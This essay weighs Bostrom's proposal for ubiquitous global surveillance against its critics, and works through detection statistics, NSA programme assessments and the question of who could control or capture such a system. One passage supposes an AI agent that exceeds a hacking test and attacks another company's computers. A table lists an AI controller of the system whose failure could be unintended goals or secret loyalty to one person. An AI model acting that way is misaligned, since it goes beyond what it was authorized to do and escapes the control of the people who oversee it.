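A global surveillance system might be in the wrong hands even without a coup, because the people who built it would have interests of their own. Hobson and Corry (2023) take up this problem in *Existential security*, a reply to the late scholar Nathan Sears, who wanted governments to treat threats to humanity's survival as matters of security. Sears drew on securitization theory, which studies how leaders justify exceptional measures by presenting something as a threat to the survival of something valuable, usually a nation. He proposed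 making humanity, rather than the nation, the thing to be protected.

Hobson and Corry fear that existential security could license "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity", with a global security elite working inside the existing hierarchy of states. States have long justified wars and interventions as the defence of human life or civilization, and powerful groups have sometimes refused to count other people as human. The world is still divided into unequal states, so any government that claimed to act for the whole species would also be acting from its own place in that hierarchy.

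Hobson and Corry also distinguish threats from risks. A threat is direct and looming, like an army at the border, while a risk consists of conditions that might make harm possible later. Emergency measures against an army can end when the army goes home, but it is hard to see when emergency measures against the mere possibility of a dangerous invention would end. They treat Bostrom's paper as the most dramatic sign so far of where treating risks as emergencies may lead.

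The Serbian astronomer Milan Ćirković, who edited *Global Catastrophic Risks* with Bostrom, thinks Bostrom's critics misunderstand him. On Ćirković's reading, the measures in Bostrom's paper become more severe only in proportion to the threat. That answers the charge that Bostrom wants drastic measures whatever the danger, but it leaves open who would assess the threat. A government that controlled the secret evidence would have an obvious reason to exaggerate the threat.

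Still, leaders can exploit a real danger. An engineered pandemic would be just as deadly even if "humanity" is a convenient slogan for powerful states. Hobson and Corry leave open whether existential security would bring necessary collective measures or erode ordinary politics, and they do not estimate how likely either outcome is. Their argument is more useful for testing a particular proposal, by asking which governments would run it and how the weaker ones could refuse.

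### The Ye Wenjie effect

Surveillance might also increase the number of people who want to destroy the world, a group Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual". In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects that Bostrom says little about where these people come from. Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism, in which he includes both repressive regimes and totalitarian ideologies, radicalizes a significant fraction of them.

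He takes the name from Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. During China's Cultural Revolution, Red Guards beat Ye Wenjie's father to death in front of her. The authorities brand her a traitor and send her to a labour brigade, but because she is a gifted astrophysicist, the military later recruits her to work at a secret base with a powerful radio transmitter. By then she despises humanity, and when a message from another planet warns humans to stay silent, she answers it and invites an invasion.

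Ćirković fears a vicious circle in which governments expand surveillance and global policing, producing a creeping totalitarianism that radicalizes more people. This would make the world more vulnerable and give governments a reason to expand surveillance again. He recommends research on deradicalization, and he hopes that people who turned against humanity because they hated a totalitarian government still have a moral core that would make them easier to deradicalize.

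The evidence for the effect is slight. Ćirković cites scholars of totalitarianism such as Hannah Arendt, but no studies of how people become terrorists. His main case is fictional, and he mentions a counterexample from the same novel. Ye's chief collaborator, the American billionaire Mike Evans, reaches the same position through radical environmentalism. Outside fiction, the cult Aum Shinrikyo grew up in democratic Japan. Ye herself turned against humanity because of her father's murder and her own persecution. To support the argument, research on radicalization would have to show that surveillance without such violence has a similar effect.

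Even if the Ye Wenjie effect is real, it would have to be large to cancel out the benefit of a system that worked. Suppose police now intercept half of all would-be attackers and the new system would intercept 99 per cent. The number who got through would fall from 50 in every hundred to one, so the system would have to multiply the number of would-be attackers by fifty to cancel out that benefit. If it raised interception only from 50 to 75 per cent, doubling their number would be enough. The effect is therefore a stronger objection to intrusive surveillance that works moderately well than to the near-perfect kind Bostrom describes.

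This calculation omits the risk from insiders, which the plot illustrates. The state that persecuted Ye also gave her access to the transmitter. A global monitoring system would give unusual powers to large numbers of employees, and some of them might come to hate the system.

Ćirković's other proposal is to map possible technologies in advance, like the "tech trees" in video games, so that researchers can find the dangerous branches and avoid them. He compares Bostrom to a car owner who knows nothing about engines and concludes that repair is hopeless instead of asking a mechanic. But a mechanic works on a machine that people designed and many have already repaired, and nobody has that kind of knowledge of future technology. A map that showed where the dangerous inventions lay would also help anyone who wanted to build them.

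### Antidotes and defences without a watcher

The critics' argument depends heavily on the claim that humanity has other ways to protect itself. Tabarrok argues that dangerous technologies have antidotes, usually more than one. Surveillance of laboratories might stop a bioterrorist, but so might cheap vaccines, better protective equipment or changes to the human immune system. He suggests protecting against easily made nuclear weapons with blast-resistant buildings, or with vehicles powerful enough to let people live very far apart. Wealth also helps, because a richer society can afford more protection.

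He then argues that faster progress would be safer, using the example of an urn that holds one black ball and one white ball that is its antidote. If people draw one ball at a time, the black one comes first half the time, but if they draw both together, they always have the antidote. In a larger urn, drawing several balls at once makes it more likely that an antidote will arrive before the danger or alongside it. And if a discovery leaves a few years to find the antidote, faster research improves the chance of finding it in time.

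But discovering a defence does not put it into use. An attacker may need to release a pathogen only once, while a vaccine has to reach billions of people. Tabarrok replied that an antidote has to be cheap enough as well as effective. For a virus that costs its maker $5 per infection, that might be a vaccine at $1 a dose or a mask at 50 cents. Discovering a threat and such an antidote at the same time would be safe, but his reply assumes, without showing it, that every dangerous technology has an antidote that good. Tabarrok admits that he cannot disprove the view that some technology is incompatible with civilization under any circumstances.

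He also doesn't think the safe record so far proves much. He estimates that humanity has made over 500 million inventions and discoveries without destroying itself, so the risk from an average one must be tiny. But if the rate of invention keeps growing, people might make three billion a year by 2200. He uses the record to derive limits on the risk per invention. Under the most favourable limit, humanity's survival so far would have been about as likely as a coin toss, and its chance of getting through one such year would be roughly 12 per cent. He doesn't offer this as a forecast, since a civilization that reached 2200 would have a much longer safe record and so a lower estimate of the risk.

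Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, puts more weight on choosing which technologies to accelerate. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (Fortune, 2023), he calls his position "d/acc", for defensive accelerationism, though the "d" can also stand for decentralized, democratic or differential. He wants people to speed up protective technologies more than harmful ones, and to favour those that spread power. He complains of too many plans to save the world by "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power" (quoted by Unchained).

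Unlike surveillance, an air filter protects people without anyone watching them or knowing who released a pathogen. In *d/acc: one year later*, Buterin (2025) likens the defence he favours to democratic Switzerland, or to Zomia, a highland region of Southeast Asia that was historically close to anarchy. He contrasts both with medieval feudalism, under which people sheltering in a castle depended on the lord who owned it. He reports progress on open-source vaccines, growing interest in clean indoor air, and the use of cryptographic proofs in government identity systems. These proofs let people establish one fact about themselves without revealing the rest.

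This is enough only if defence can keep up with attack. Buterin is optimistic because one generation of technology has often solved the problems that the previous one caused, as with smog, acid rain and the damage to the ozone layer. Those problems built up over years, which gave people time to respond. A weapon that killed most of humanity on its first use could leave too few survivors to develop the next generation of technology.

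CryptoRank reports that Buterin now acknowledges that he described good technologies in his original essay but wrote too little about stopping bad ones. He suggests that making users of AI legally liable for what they do with it would fit his approach. Liability might make companies and ordinary users more careful, but it would not deter the apocalyptic residual, the people who would destroy civilization even if it ruined them too.

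Refusing to build the system also risks humanity's whole future. If somebody invents a cheap weapon of mass destruction before an adequate defence exists, a free society could lose everything as completely as one whose rulers had seized control of the surveillance system. Ćirković concedes in a note that something like the High-tech Panopticon may prove necessary if humanity is unlucky. Refusal also might not keep people free. One of Caplan's readers observed that frightened populations have often handed power to anyone who promised order, and cited the chaos in interwar Germany as part of the reason for the Nazis' rise.

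## Building the system now, holding it in reserve, or waiting

Many people who would refuse to wear a camera today might accept one if someone had just published instructions for making a plague at home. One compromise, then, is to build ubiquitous surveillance only when a specific threat appears. Another is to build the equipment early and leave it switched off. How well either would work depends largely on how much warning humanity would get.

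### Waiting for a specific threat

Brewer roughly favors waiting, writing that worldwide real-time surveillance is not a good idea "as things stand". People who wait will have given up nothing if the dangerous technology never comes, and if it does, they will at least know what they are giving up their privacy for.

Bostrom objects that the system would take many years to build, while the warning might come only hours or days before it is needed. He imagines a leading laboratory publishing a paper and, the following week, a blogger in search of readers explaining how anybody could use the result to cause mass destruction. The government might then need to start watching everyone almost immediately, too soon to make billions of sensors, train the software and win public support.

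International agreement could take even longer. Governments would have to justify the arrangement, answer objections, negotiate terms and set up institutions, and a country that agreed early might change its mind before the last one signed. A single dominant power, if one existed, could act faster. Bostrom cites the Cold War as a precedent. Both superpowers recognized that they might be annihilated, and the world spent well over $10 trillion on nuclear weapons, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. He acknowledges in a note that governments dealt successfully with ozone depletion through the Montreal Protocol. But that treaty required them to phase out some industrial chemicals, a much smaller demand than putting every citizen under observation.

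Bostrom adds that the warning could even come after the deadline. People might deny the danger until it was too late, or governments might be unable to explain it without telling attackers what to do.

The argument from timing is strongest for a discovery that is sudden and immediately usable. Bostrom also describes slower cases, such as a dangerous biological technique that at first requires special equipment and that an average person might not be able to master for several years. During those years, everyone capable of an attack might work in one type of laboratory, so screening the staff could give governments time to prepare a more lasting solution. The first uses of a weapon that destroyed one city at a time might also serve as a warning. Waiting could then lead to millions of deaths without necessarily ending civilization, provided governments acted before hundreds more attacks followed.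 But if the weapon were a sufficiently contagious and deadly pathogen, governments might not be able to act in time after its first release.

Waiting would be safer if people could see further ahead. Ćirković complains that surveillance and policing deal with a dangerous technology only after it has appeared, and he hopes that his proposed map of possible inventions would let people act beforehand. It would draw on "exploratory engineering", the study of techniques that known physics allows but nobody can build yet. A good map might give decades of warning instead of days. But Ćirković acknowledges that a technology nobody has predicted probably has only weak links to existing knowledge. The map would therefore tend to miss the most surprising discoveries, which are the ones that make waiting dangerous.

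### Holding the system in reserve

Bostrom suggests that governments could, at least in theory, build the surveillance system in advance and use very little of it at first. They would then have the capacity for preventive policing that they now lack, and people could live much as they do now until an emergency.

He admits that even an idle system might make oppression more likely, and he quotes the objection at length from Julian Sanchez, a researcher at the Cato Institute. Sanchez was writing in June 2013, during the dispute over the American government's bulk collection of phone records. Two other libertarians, Roger Pilon and Richard Epstein, had defended the programme and said that its critics could not cite a single abuse in twelve years. Sanchez replied that outsiders could not have compiled a record of abuses in such a secret programme. Many of the abuses uncovered by the Church Committee,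 a Senate inquiry of the 1970s, had stayed hidden for decades.

Sanchez also argued that a clean record would not make a surveillance system safe. He asked readers to imagine compulsory cameras in people's homes, which the authorities could activate only with a warrant and which they used lawfully for many years. The cameras would still be "difficult to dismantle", and they would be too powerful a means of control if they ever passed to people who wanted to use them against the public, whether from panic, malice or misplaced confidence in their own judgement. He judged a surveillance system by how far it shifts the balance towards government control, even if nobody objects to its present use. Salon's *Turnkey totalitarianism* (2013) gave his argument that label the next day, and added that people who trust the current government might not trust the next one. Bostrom used the same phrase six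 years later.

Bostrom's reserve system would be more dangerous than Sanchez's cameras in one respect. Courts normally issue warrants for particular places or people, but a government looking for unknown attackers would have to switch on everybody's devices at once. Somebody would need the authority to do this within hours, leaving legislatures and courts little time to object. Switching the system off might be harder still. Bostrom says a period of vulnerability ends only when people can afford an adequate defence or lose the ability to make the weapon. If neither happens, the world stays vulnerable permanently, and even an honest government would have no obvious date to switch it off.

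An unused system might also fail when people needed it. Bostrom notes that bugs and institutional design flaws may become apparent only after a period of normal operation. Software that has to tell a bomb-maker from a hobbyist would need testing on real behaviour, and its operators would need practice. A government could not be confident that an idle system worked, but testing it thoroughly would already mean watching a lot of people. Trials with volunteers would help, but probably few volunteers would be planning mass murder, so they would be a weak test of whether the system could detect someone who was.

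Benjamin Wittes, who writes about national security law, replied to Sanchez that the capability should be kept and controlled by law. In Cato Unbound's *Legal Safeguards, Not Disarmament* (2014), he compares the risk that the National Security Agency is spying on ordinary people with the risk that it knows nothing about the people it ought to be watching. Techdirt's *Saying That You're Not Concerned Because The NSA Isn't Interested In You* (2014) quotes his concession that the agency's capabilities would be "the tools of a police state" in the wrong hands, but he finds the laws and compliance mechanisms robust enough to reassure him. Sanchez answered that surveillance also affects people nobody is watching, because it can shape who holds power and which ideas prevail.

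Wittes's reply holds only while the rules work, and Sanchez was asking what happens once they stop working. A new ruler can repeal a law much faster than citizens can remove a camera from every home. But Sanchez was writing about phone records and ordinary terrorism. Bostrom points out that people debating surveillance usually weigh privacy against small attacks, and by his standards even those of 11 September 2001 were small. Sanchez gives a good reason to think that a reserve system has a drawback even when nobody abuses it, but he does not show that this drawback would outweigh preventing the loss of civilization.

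### Whether a careful project could forestall a worse one

Bostrom also replies that even if any well-intentioned surveillance project would carry a significant risk of totalitarianism, starting one might still lower the total risk, because a careful project begun in a period of calm might pre-empt a cruder one begun in a crisis.

The crude alternatives could be very bad. Bostrom thinks frightened states might launch a crash programme of universal surveillance, and might also imprison anyone judged, on unreliable indicators, to have more than a 1 per cent chance of trying to destroy a city. He expects that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. A government that already had the "freedom tags" of his High-tech Panopticon could make these suspects wear them instead, which would be much milder than prison.

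Whether the careful project lowers the total risk depends on how likely the crisis is and on what the government does with the system if the crisis comes. Suppose a crisis that would set off a crash programme has a 20 per cent chance of happening, and the programme would lead to lasting tyranny 30 per cent of the time. Without a careful project, the risk of tyranny by this route is 6 per cent. Now suppose a careful project would lead to tyranny 5 per cent of the time without a crisis and 10 per cent of the time with one. The total risk is again 6 per cent, with 4 percentage points from the case without a crisis and 2 from the case with one.

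These numbers are invented, but they show what Bostrom's argument depends on. If the chance of a crisis were 50 per cent, the risk of tyranny would be 15 per cent without the careful project and 7.5 per cent with it. If the chance of a crisis stayed at 20 per cent but the government responded by removing the safeguards, the careful system might lead to tyranny in 20 per cent of crises instead of 10. The total risk would then be 8 per cent, and the careful project would have made tyranny more likely.

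The argument is weakest about the crisis itself. A panicked government that inherits a careful system can keep the cameras and remove the restrictions instead of building a crude system of its own. Governments have expanded surveillance powers after earlier crises, and the expansion is not always visible in the law. In *Statement of Julian Sanchez*, Sanchez (2013) told the Senate Judiciary Committee about powers that the public had understood to be limited when Congress passed them. He was discussing court opinions on a programme that had used one such power to collect internet metadata in bulk.

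Bostrom's point that construction time makes waiting dangerous also counts against pre-emption, because the same delay gives people some protection against their own government. If universal surveillance takes many years to build, a panicked government cannot impose it quickly, and the panic may fade or voters may remove the government before the system is ready. A government that already had the equipment could start using it immediately. The delay would not prevent mass arrests, which require only police and prisons, so a careful surveillance system already in place might still spare some people from arrest.

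A careful surveillance project in one country would not necessarily prevent a crude one in another. Bostrom concedes in a note that even a system that worked exactly as intended might inspire others without the same democratic safeguards. He adds that a well-intentioned project might be subverted during implementation. With nearly two hundred governments, the one running the careful project would have to persuade most of the others to copy its restrictions as well as its technology.

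It is also unclear who would begin such a project. Bostrom describes two routes to the Panopticon, gradual drift and a crash programme, and neither is a deliberate, well-designed effort in a time of calm. In such a time, engineers would have time to add technical safeguards, such as requiring several independent bodies to approve any use of the system, but voters would have little reason to accept it. Bostrom says that the will to take strong preventive action may never appear without overwhelming evidence of the danger.

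He claims only that pre-emption might work, and his case does not rest entirely on it. He says the protection might be worth it even if a careful project raised the risk of totalitarianism overall. That may be true, but then the project's defence has to rest on how many catastrophes it would prevent.

### What people stand to lose under each policy

Another option is to stop at the partial measures Bostrom would begin with and monitor only particular laboratories and materials. A later ruler would then inherit no cameras in people's homes. Bostrom warns that such measures cover "only special subsets of scenarios" and that the protection might be temporary. Existing controls on biological research, for example, are not coordinated globally, so an attacker can look for a country with laxer rules. They also focus on samples of microorganisms, although the danger lies increasingly in information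 and technology. Hobson and Corry have the opposite worry, that scholars of existential risk are asking for protection against a growing range of things, including scientific research and the spread of knowledge. Still, targeted monitoring suits a technique that specialists master years before anyone else, and in that case it could provide the warning that a policy of waiting requires.

| Policy | Possible loss if the dangerous technology arrives | Possible loss if it never arrives |
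|---|---|---|
| Wait for a specific threat | Civilization, if the warning is too short; otherwise, freedom under a hastily built system | Nothing, unless a false alarm sets off a crash programme |
| Monitor particular laboratories and materials | Civilization, if the weapon needs neither | Some researchers' privacy, and some slower research |
| Build the system and hold it in reserve | Privacy once somebody switches it on, and civilization if it fails on first use | The cost of construction, and freedom if a later ruler turns the key |
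| Build the system and run it now | Privacy from the start, and civilization if an attacker gets past it | Privacy and money for no protection against catastrophe, and freedom if somebody captures the system |

No policy is best in both columns. If the technology never arrives, waiting has the smallest downside and the further benefit of keeping open the option to build later. If the technology arrives slowly, waiting may work nearly as well as building early, especially if governments also use targeted monitoring. The reserve system has a clear advantage only against a weapon that appears suddenly, is easy to use and takes long enough to prepare that someone watching could intervene.

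Governments would have to weigh the chance of such a weapon against the danger of keeping the system in the years before it appeared. If the chance of capture were one in a thousand each year, building the system fifty years before the weapon appeared would add about a 5 per cent risk of capture.

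## How much catastrophe surveillance could prevent

Whether a 5 per cent risk of capture is worth taking depends on how much protection surveillance provides. Bostrom thinks that a state making full use of today's technology could already cope with a considerable share of the inventions that would let individuals cause mass destruction, and that better surveillance technology will greatly increase that share. He adds that success depends on how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether observers can distinguish them from behaviour that nobody wants to forbid. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because nearly everyone under observation would be innocent.

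### Finding 8,000 people among eight billion

At the low end of Bostrom's guess, one person in a million, the apocalyptic residual contains 8,000 plotters. Suppose software watches everybody, flags every plotter and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of innocent people. It would raise 8 million false alarms, and only about one alarm in a thousand would be real. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. Even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms when its target is rare enough.

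An alarm like this could not justify an arrest. The frightened public Bostrom describes would accept jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, but a government that jailed everyone the software flagged would jail a thousand innocent people for each one.

Misses are a harder problem than false alarms. If a single success is fatal and each plotter tries once, humanity survives only if the system stops all 8,000. If the system misses each plotter with independent probability *m*, the chance of stopping them all is (1 − *m*)⁸⁰⁰⁰. For that chance to be at least 90 per cent, *m* can be no more than about 1.3 in 100,000. A system that stopped 99.99 per cent of plotters would give humanity only a 45 per cent chance of survival, and one that stopped 99.9 per cent would give it about one chance in 3,000. If a new generation of 8,000 plotters replaced the first, *m* would have to be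 half as large to keep the odds at 90 per cent across both generations.

Repeated observation reduces the number of plotters the software misses. Suppose it catches nine in ten on any given day, and each day is an independent chance. After five days it would have missed only one in 100,000, which is good enough. But if it also wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of innocent people each day, it raises about 40 million false alarms over the same five days. The low miss rate also depends on the plot lasting five days. If somebody could prepare an attack in an afternoon, the software might have only one chance to detect them.

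In Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon, a human officer provides a second check by reviewing whatever the software finds suspicious. If officers correctly clear 99.9 per cent of the innocent people, 8 million false alarms shrink to 8,000, and about half of the remaining suspects are real plotters. The workload is manageable, since at ten minutes each, about 170,000 officers could review 8 million alarms in one eight-hour day. But officers would also mistakenly clear some plotters the software had caught. If the software and the officers each miss one plotter in 100,000, the chance of survival is about 85 per cent, compared with 92 per cent if only the software makes mistakes.

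In principle, combining repeated observation with several checks could reduce both missed plotters and false alarms. This works only to the extent that the errors are independent, and many wouldn't be. If a chemistry teacher's hobby triggers a false alarm on Monday, it will probably trigger another on Tuesday. More seriously, if the system cannot distinguish one plotter in 10,000 from an ordinary person, further observation won't catch that plotter. The chance of survival then cannot exceed 45 per cent, even if the system catches every other plotter.

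The result also depends on the other assumptions. If the apocalyptic residual is one person in 100 million, there are only 80 plotters, and the system could miss 1.3 in 1,000 of them and still give humanity a 90 per cent chance of survival. The false alarm problem would be worse, however, because only about one alarm in 100,000 would be real. If nine attempts in ten fail without police help, the system could miss ten times as many plotters. The assumption that matters most is that a single success is fatal.

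### What an imperfect system would buy

Bostrom's five roughly equally likely cases range from a weapon that kills a million people per attack to one that kills everyone. If nobody stopped 8,000 attackers, any of these weapons would exceed his threshold of about 1.2 billion deaths. The table shows what happens if surveillance stops some of the attackers and each remaining attack kills its full number.

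| Share of attackers stopped | Attacks that succeed | Most destructive weapon for which deaths stay below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 800 | One that kills a million people per attack |
| 99% | 80 | One that kills ten million |
| 99.9% | 8 | One that kills a hundred million |
| 99.999% | Usually none | One that kills everyone, about 92 per cent of the time |

So an imperfect system is still useful. In the first three rows, each tenfold cut in misses protects civilization against one more of Bostrom's five weapons. This protection is limited, though, since 800 million people still die in the worst case in each of those rows.

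Surveillance also protects us first from the weapons that humanity would be most likely to survive, and last from those that could cause extinction. Someone willing to risk permanent tyranny only to avoid another permanent loss therefore needs the reliability in the bottom row, where the system fails only once in 100,000 times. Very few systems are that reliable against people who are trying to beat them.

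### What phone records and targeted collection achieved

No state has built such a detector, so the evidence is from narrower programmes. The most detailed public assessments come from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent American agency that had access to classified files.

In the first programme it studied, a bulk collection under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, the National Security Agency (NSA) obtained nearly all the call records of certain American phone companies. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. The NSA kept them for five years. Once one of 22 designated officials found reasonable suspicion that a number was linked to terrorism, analysts could retrieve that number's contacts, the contacts of those contacts, and the contacts one step further out. They could do this almost instantly, whereas requests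 to individual phone companies might take days.

After Edward Snowden revealed the programme in 2013, the intelligence agencies compiled a list of 54 counterterrorism successes, 12 of which involved the phone records. PCLOB (2014) reviewed all 12. In five, the records helped show that a foreign suspect or plot had no American connection. In seven, they added or confirmed details about people the government already knew about, and in four they provided quick leads in an urgent investigation. (Some cases fell into more than one group.) The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. It knew of no case in which the records directly helped discover an unknown plot or disrupt an attack.

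The programme had arguably identified an unknown terrorism suspect only once in seven years. The suspect, Basaaly Moalin of San Diego, had sent money to the Somali group al-Shabaab. He was not planning an attack, and the FBI had investigated him before and closed the case for lack of information. The board thought the FBI might well have found him without the NSA's help.

In July 2014, PCLOB judged the programme under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act much more favourably. This programme collects the contents of emails and calls, but the NSA must target a particular foreigner abroad each time. It had 89,138 targets in 2013. In about 30 of the cases the board reviewed, the programme supplied the first lead to unknown terrorists or plots, and in about 20 more it supported an existing investigation. Together these cases led to well over a hundred arrests. The vast majority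 of the cases seem to have started with narrow surveillance of one person the government already had reason to suspect.

Both assessments discuss a plot to bomb the New York subway. In September 2009, the NSA was monitoring the email address of an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan when an unknown person in the United States wrote to him urgently asking for advice about explosives. The FBI identified the writer as Najibullah Zazi, who lived near Denver, and followed him as he drove to New York to carry out the attack. The board says the plot might have succeeded without the initial tip, which came from Section 702 surveillance. The bulk phone records added only a phone number for an accomplice the FBI already knew about from other sources.

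The Zazi case also shows roughly how much work one real alarm can take. More than a hundred agents from the FBI's Denver office worked on it, along with many police officers and agents in New York. Even so, the investigators accidentally tipped Zazi off, and he gave up the plan and flew home before they arrested him. If each of 8 million alarms needed a hundred agents, the police would have to employ a tenth of humanity. A worldwide system would have to clear almost all of its alarms after a few minutes' attention, and it might clear a real plotter by mistake.

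The base rate helps to explain why targeted collection did so much better, because plotters are more common among people already under suspicion. Suppose one in a hundred of the people whom investigators have reason to suspect is a plotter. Among 100,000 such people, the detector from the earlier example would flag 1,000 plotters and only about 99 innocent people, so more than nine alarms in ten would be real.

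But targeted surveillance needs an initial lead. The NSA noticed Zazi because he wrote to a man it was already watching. A terrorist network has couriers, recruiters and paymasters, and any of them may lead investigators to the rest. Someone in the apocalyptic residual who acts alone, out of delusion or a private grievance, may never contact anyone the police know of. Bostrom's argument for watching everyone rests largely on such people, and a good record against al-Qaeda is weak evidence about how to find them.

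The board's case counts also have limits. Most of the cases came from a list the agencies compiled after the leaks, when they badly needed successes to show, and an arrest does not prove that an attack would otherwise have succeeded. In one case, the NSA's monitoring of an extremist in Yemen led the FBI to people in the United States who had discussed bombing the New York Stock Exchange. The board described their plan as in its very initial stages in its January report, but wrote in its July report that they had already abandoned it.

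The evidence against bulk collection is also narrower than it looks. PCLOB pointed out that intelligence work is cumulative and that a programme can be valuable without providing the one clue that stops an attack. The NSA's analysts started with a suspicious number and traced its contacts, rather than searching the whole population's phone records for plotters. The programme's poor results suggest that collecting everyone's records adds little when investigators can already get the records of particular suspects, but they don't show how well cameras worn around everyone's necks would work.

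### Whether better technology changes the result

Defenders of surveillance can therefore reply that phone records from 2009 are a poor guide to what modern sensors and AI could do. A camera can show somebody handling dangerous materials, which a call record cannot. In Bostrom's scheme, AI interprets the video as it arrives, so human officers need to review only the feeds it flags. He also thinks states' ability to monitor their own citizens is growing faster than any trend towards global governance.

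Better software could plausibly solve much of the false-alarm problem. If it wrongly flagged one innocent person in a million instead of one in a thousand, it would raise only 8,000 false alarms, about one for each real plotter. It could also consider context, such as whether a person mixing chemicals teaches chemistry.

The official evidence from 2025 and 2026 doesn't test how much catastrophe ubiquitous surveillance could prevent, because it concerns Section 702, which still works by targeting particular foreigners. Bloomberg Government's *Expiring Spy Law Has Key Role in Trump’s Daily Brief, Board Says* (2026) reports a finding by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board that 63 per cent of the articles in the president's daily intelligence brief in 2025 contained information from the programme. That figure measures how heavily analysts rely on the programme, not how much harm it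 prevents. The board's staff also concluded that the programme continues to provide significant intelligence value, but Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) notes that they issued their report when the five-seat board lacked the three members it needs for a quorum.

Congress then let the law lapse in June 2026, but this was not a clean test of what happens without it. Collection can continue for as long as the existing court authorization lasts, according to KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). None of this is evidence that the programme fails. The evidence supports the value of watching selected foreigners closely, but it is of very little help in judging whether software can find an unknown plotter in the general population.

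Even if somebody built software that was good enough, it would be hard to confirm that it was. To be 95 per cent confident that a system misses no more than 1.3 plotters in 100,000, its designers would need to test it on roughly 230,000 realistic plots without a miss. Real plots are far too rare for this. PCLOB's favourable assessment of Section 702 drew on about 50 cases, and nobody can count the plots that a programme missed. Designers could stage hundreds of thousands of mock plots, but these would only contain the kinds of behaviour they had thought of. And if the same software interpreted every camera feed in the world, any kind of plot it missed in one place would be missed everywhere.

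### Dangers that cameras on the public would not catch

Some catastrophes would begin with a government rather than a member of the public. A scientist in a secret government weapons laboratory could wear one of Bostrom's "freedom tags", but the video would go to the government that employed him. Foreign intelligence is more useful here. PCLOB says that the United States also uses Section 702 against people and governments that spread weapons of mass destruction, and found the programme highly valuable for its purposes outside counterterrorism. But Section 702 targets selected foreigners rather than everyone, and a government that finds another state's weapons programme may still be unable to stop it.

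Surveillance would also have difficulty catching attackers who work inside trusted institutions. In the autumn of 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States and made 17 others ill. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was a microbiologist at the army's biodefence laboratory, who died in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. A National Research Council panel later said that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax had come from. If the FBI was right, the attacker's job gave him lawful access to the pathogen, and much of what he did with it would have looked like work. A camera might have recorded something odd, but somebody would have had to notice it. Bostrom also recommends closer screening and supervision of laboratory staff, which targets this danger without requiring cameras on billions of other people.

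Accidents can happen when everybody is following the rules. The scientists who miscalculated the yield of the Castle Bravo nuclear test were doing authorized work, and the fallout poisoned people on islands downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Monitoring might catch a technician who skips a safety procedure, but it would not help when the people watching make the same mistake as the scientists.

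AI systems might also take harmful actions that nobody authorized. Suppose a company were testing an AI agent's hacking abilities, and the agent went beyond the test and attacked another company's computers. A camera on every employee would miss the attack because it would only show people at their desks. The developers could monitor the agent more closely, but that kind of surveillance does not require watching the public.

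These gaps limit what even a perfect system could achieve. Suppose the chance that some event devastates civilization this century is 10 per cent, with 4 percentage points coming from attackers whom public surveillance could reach and the other 6 from governments, insiders, accidents and AI systems. If Bostrom's five weapons are equally likely, a system that stopped 99.9 per cent of the attackers would protect civilization against three of them. It would remove three-fifths of the 4 points, reducing the total risk to 7.6 per cent. A perfect system would reduce it to 6 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, and someone who thinks that lone attackers are the main danger would put the benefit much higher. But with these numbers, the 99.9 per cent system reduces the risk by 2.4 percentage points, about half of the 5 per cent risk of capture that came from building the system fifty years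 early.

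## Who would control a global system and how it could be captured

That 5 per cent is based on an assumed one-in-a-thousand chance of capture each year. Nobody has measured the real chance, which would depend on who ran the system and on how many people a usurper would have to persuade, replace or deceive.

### The possible controllers

Bostrom leaves open who would be in charge, though he notes that a single superpower would be enough in theory. The main alternatives are a treaty body, a federation of national systems, a private company and an AI system.

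| Controller | Who appoints it | Who can stop it | Likeliest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dominant state | Its own voters or ruling party | Its own courts, voters and army | Whoever seizes power at home gets the whole world's cameras |
| Treaty body | Member governments | Members that veto its decisions or withhold money | Deadlock, and exemptions for the strongest members |
| Federation of national systems | Each government, for its own country | Domestic institutions, and pressure from other members | Frequent capture of single countries |
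| Private operator | Shareholders and directors | Governments with power over the company | Obedience to the most powerful of those governments |
| AI system | The people who train and deploy it | Anyone who can still switch it off | Goals that nobody intended, or secret loyalty to one person |

If the United States ran the system, about 96 per cent of the people being watched would live outside the country whose voters chose the government. They would have to rely on American judges and generals to protect them. No foreign army could help, because a state could impose the system only if other states were unable to resist it. Anyone who seized control of the American government would therefore gain power over every other country as well.

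A treaty body would be harder to capture, at least if its leading members had a veto, as the five permanent members of the UN Security Council do, because anyone trying to take control would have to win over several rival governments. But a veto would also let a powerful member keep inspectors out of its own laboratories. States cooperate least reliably when their vital security interests are at stake, and nearly all of this body's work would involve those interests. Its founders could avoid deadlock by letting it overrule the strongest members, but then those members could no longer block its actions if it were captured.

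A federation offers far more opportunities for capture, but each capture would do less damage. If each of 200 national systems had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being captured each year, the chance of at least one capture in any given year would be about 18 per cent, and about ten captures would be expected over fifty years. Each would be a disaster for one country, but the rest of the world would remain free to put pressure on its rulers or take in its refugees. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that every government starts out honest. Some governments already jail their opponents, and a federation would give them the surveillance equipment from the start.

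For someone worried mainly about humanity's whole future, a federation is still much safer than a dominant state, provided the national systems are independent. If all 200 governments bought their software from one company, a single hidden instruction could open every system at once.

A private operator would rarely have final control, because governments can regulate a company, prosecute its directors or nationalize it. The company might sell access or spy on its competitors, but the greater danger is that it would do whatever the most powerful government with authority over it demanded.

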